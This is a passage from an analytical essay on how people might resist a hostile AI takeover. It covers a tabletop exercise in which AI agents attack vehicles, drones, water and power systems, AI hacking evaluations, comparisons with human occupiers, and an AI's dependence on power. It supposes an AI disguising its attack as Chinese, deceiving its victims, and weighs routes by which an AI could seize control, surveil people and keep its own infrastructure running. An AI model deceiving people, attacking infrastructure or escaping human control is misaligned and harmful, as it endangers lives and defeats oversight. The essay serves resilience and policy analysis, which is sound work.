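In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody told the players who was responsible, and their preferred response depended on whom they suspected. They considered an attack by China an act of war, which might require the United States to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition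 that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly cooperate closely with China while mobilizing against it, so an AI would gain a lot by making its attack look Chinese.

In the second half, set a week later, the organizers told the players that AI agents had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were taking over factories. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. Because the organizers identified the attacker for the players, the exercise couldn't test whether a real government would do so within a week, or at all.

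Players in two of the runs also disagreed about what to ask the public to do. Some wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous, as a kind of civil defense. Others feared that people would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery. If phones and broadcasting had failed, people in each town would have to decide for themselves whether to destroy the machines.

In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telephone and internet system, so they would need a separate channel they could trust. One argument for such channels, made on a forum, uses the analogy of a chess game in which White can see only Black's pawns, while Black sees the whole board. An AI that could read everyone's messages would have Black's advantage. If leaders could talk privately, the AI would have to prepare for several possible plans at once.

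But a channel for a few leaders wouldn't help millions of people organize. The players sat together and could talk freely, so they never faced that problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three newer exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Those exercises involved human criminals misusing an AI, so they provide even less evidence about a hostile AI.

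### What AI can do in late 2026

AI has become much better at hacking since the RAND exercise. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The UK institute built the network with fairly strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the newer model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the newer model a head start.

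The institute's Cooling Tower test is closer to an attack on infrastructure because it simulates an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve it, succeeding in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63 percent of the easy challenges, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones.

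An attacker has to break into a system and then keep it down. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, notes that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects, because attackers could seldom predict what an attack would do and had too few experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, crews restored power within hours by going to substations and working the switches by hand. To cause a lasting blackout, an AI would probably have to destroy equipment or keep attacking.

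Robots do best at repetitive work in places set up for them, such as factories. Repairing a power line in a storm, or searching a house whose owner is fighting back, is much harder for robots.

### An AI compared with human occupiers

Resistance movements have often exploited their occupiers' need for labor and obedience. Germany needed French railway workers to run its trains and Jewish prisoners to sew its officers' clothes, and some people in both groups used their jobs to attack the Germans. An AI would have no such need if robots could mine metals, make chips, maintain power plants and build more robots. Until then, a strike by the workers it depended on could do it serious harm. But it might need only some engineers and technicians, whom it could pay or threaten, and then no one else could harm it by striking.

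Occupiers have also been short of people to watch the population. German security divisions in the Soviet Union had one or two soldiers per square mile. Karnofsky's 300 million AI copies would be about one for every 27 people on Earth, compared with one Stasi employee or informer for every 57 East Germans. Unlike a Stasi informer, who could sit in a friend's kitchen, a copy would depend entirely on sensors and human helpers for information. The copies would therefore end the shortage only if enough sensors kept working, and the AI would still need robots or people to make arrests.

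Human forces get tired, and some refuse orders or change sides. Egypt's army wouldn't fire on the crowds in 2011, and the shah's army declared itself neutral in 1979. Copies of a model don't get tired or have relatives among the protesters. Karnofsky assumes the copies would all keep the same goals, in which case they wouldn't defect either. Models from different companies might not share goals, and even copies of one model could come to disagree if they had different instructions. If an AI used human guards, they could still change sides.

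If an AI took control everywhere at once, a resistance would also lack outside allies like those the French saboteurs had in London. If it controlled only some countries, the others could still help. An AI that stayed loyal to people could also be an ally, if one existed and people could tell it from an impostor.

Wars between people also end. Poland's Home Army saved its main rising for the German retreat, and Lithuania's partisans held out partly because they expected a war that never came. Human rulers run out of money, face other enemies and die. An AI might have none of these limits if no rival could defeat it and its goals never changed. People with no prospect of liberation would have less reason to wait and prepare. They might give up or fight sooner, as some did in the Warsaw ghetto once they were certain that the Germans meant to kill them.

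### What a blackout would do to the AI

An AI also needs much of the infrastructure it might want to destroy. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five things an advanced AI depends on: data centers, networks, autonomous robots, factories, and power generation and distribution. He argues that it would need all five to operate worldwide, but might survive in one place with only some of them.

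Backup generators would not keep a large data center running for long without fuel deliveries. At roughly a quarter of a liter of diesel per kilowatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data center would burn about 600,000 liters a day, or around 20 tanker trucks. Refineries and fuel pumps need electricity too. Chips and transformers eventually fail, and replacing them requires factories with suppliers in many countries.

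An AI with its own power plants, fuel and network links could cut off everyone else with less risk to itself. It would first have to separate its systems from the public's, which may be hard to get right. Iran's government disconnected even its own officials in January 2026, perhaps by mistake, but it kept selected users online during its next shutdown.

An AI that cut only the public's phones and internet would harm itself much less than one that also cut the power, but it would leave people with electricity for printing presses, radios and workshops. If it cut the power too and retreated to a few protected sites, it might survive there for years, but with far fewer copies of itself, and Karnofsky's argument depends on there being many.
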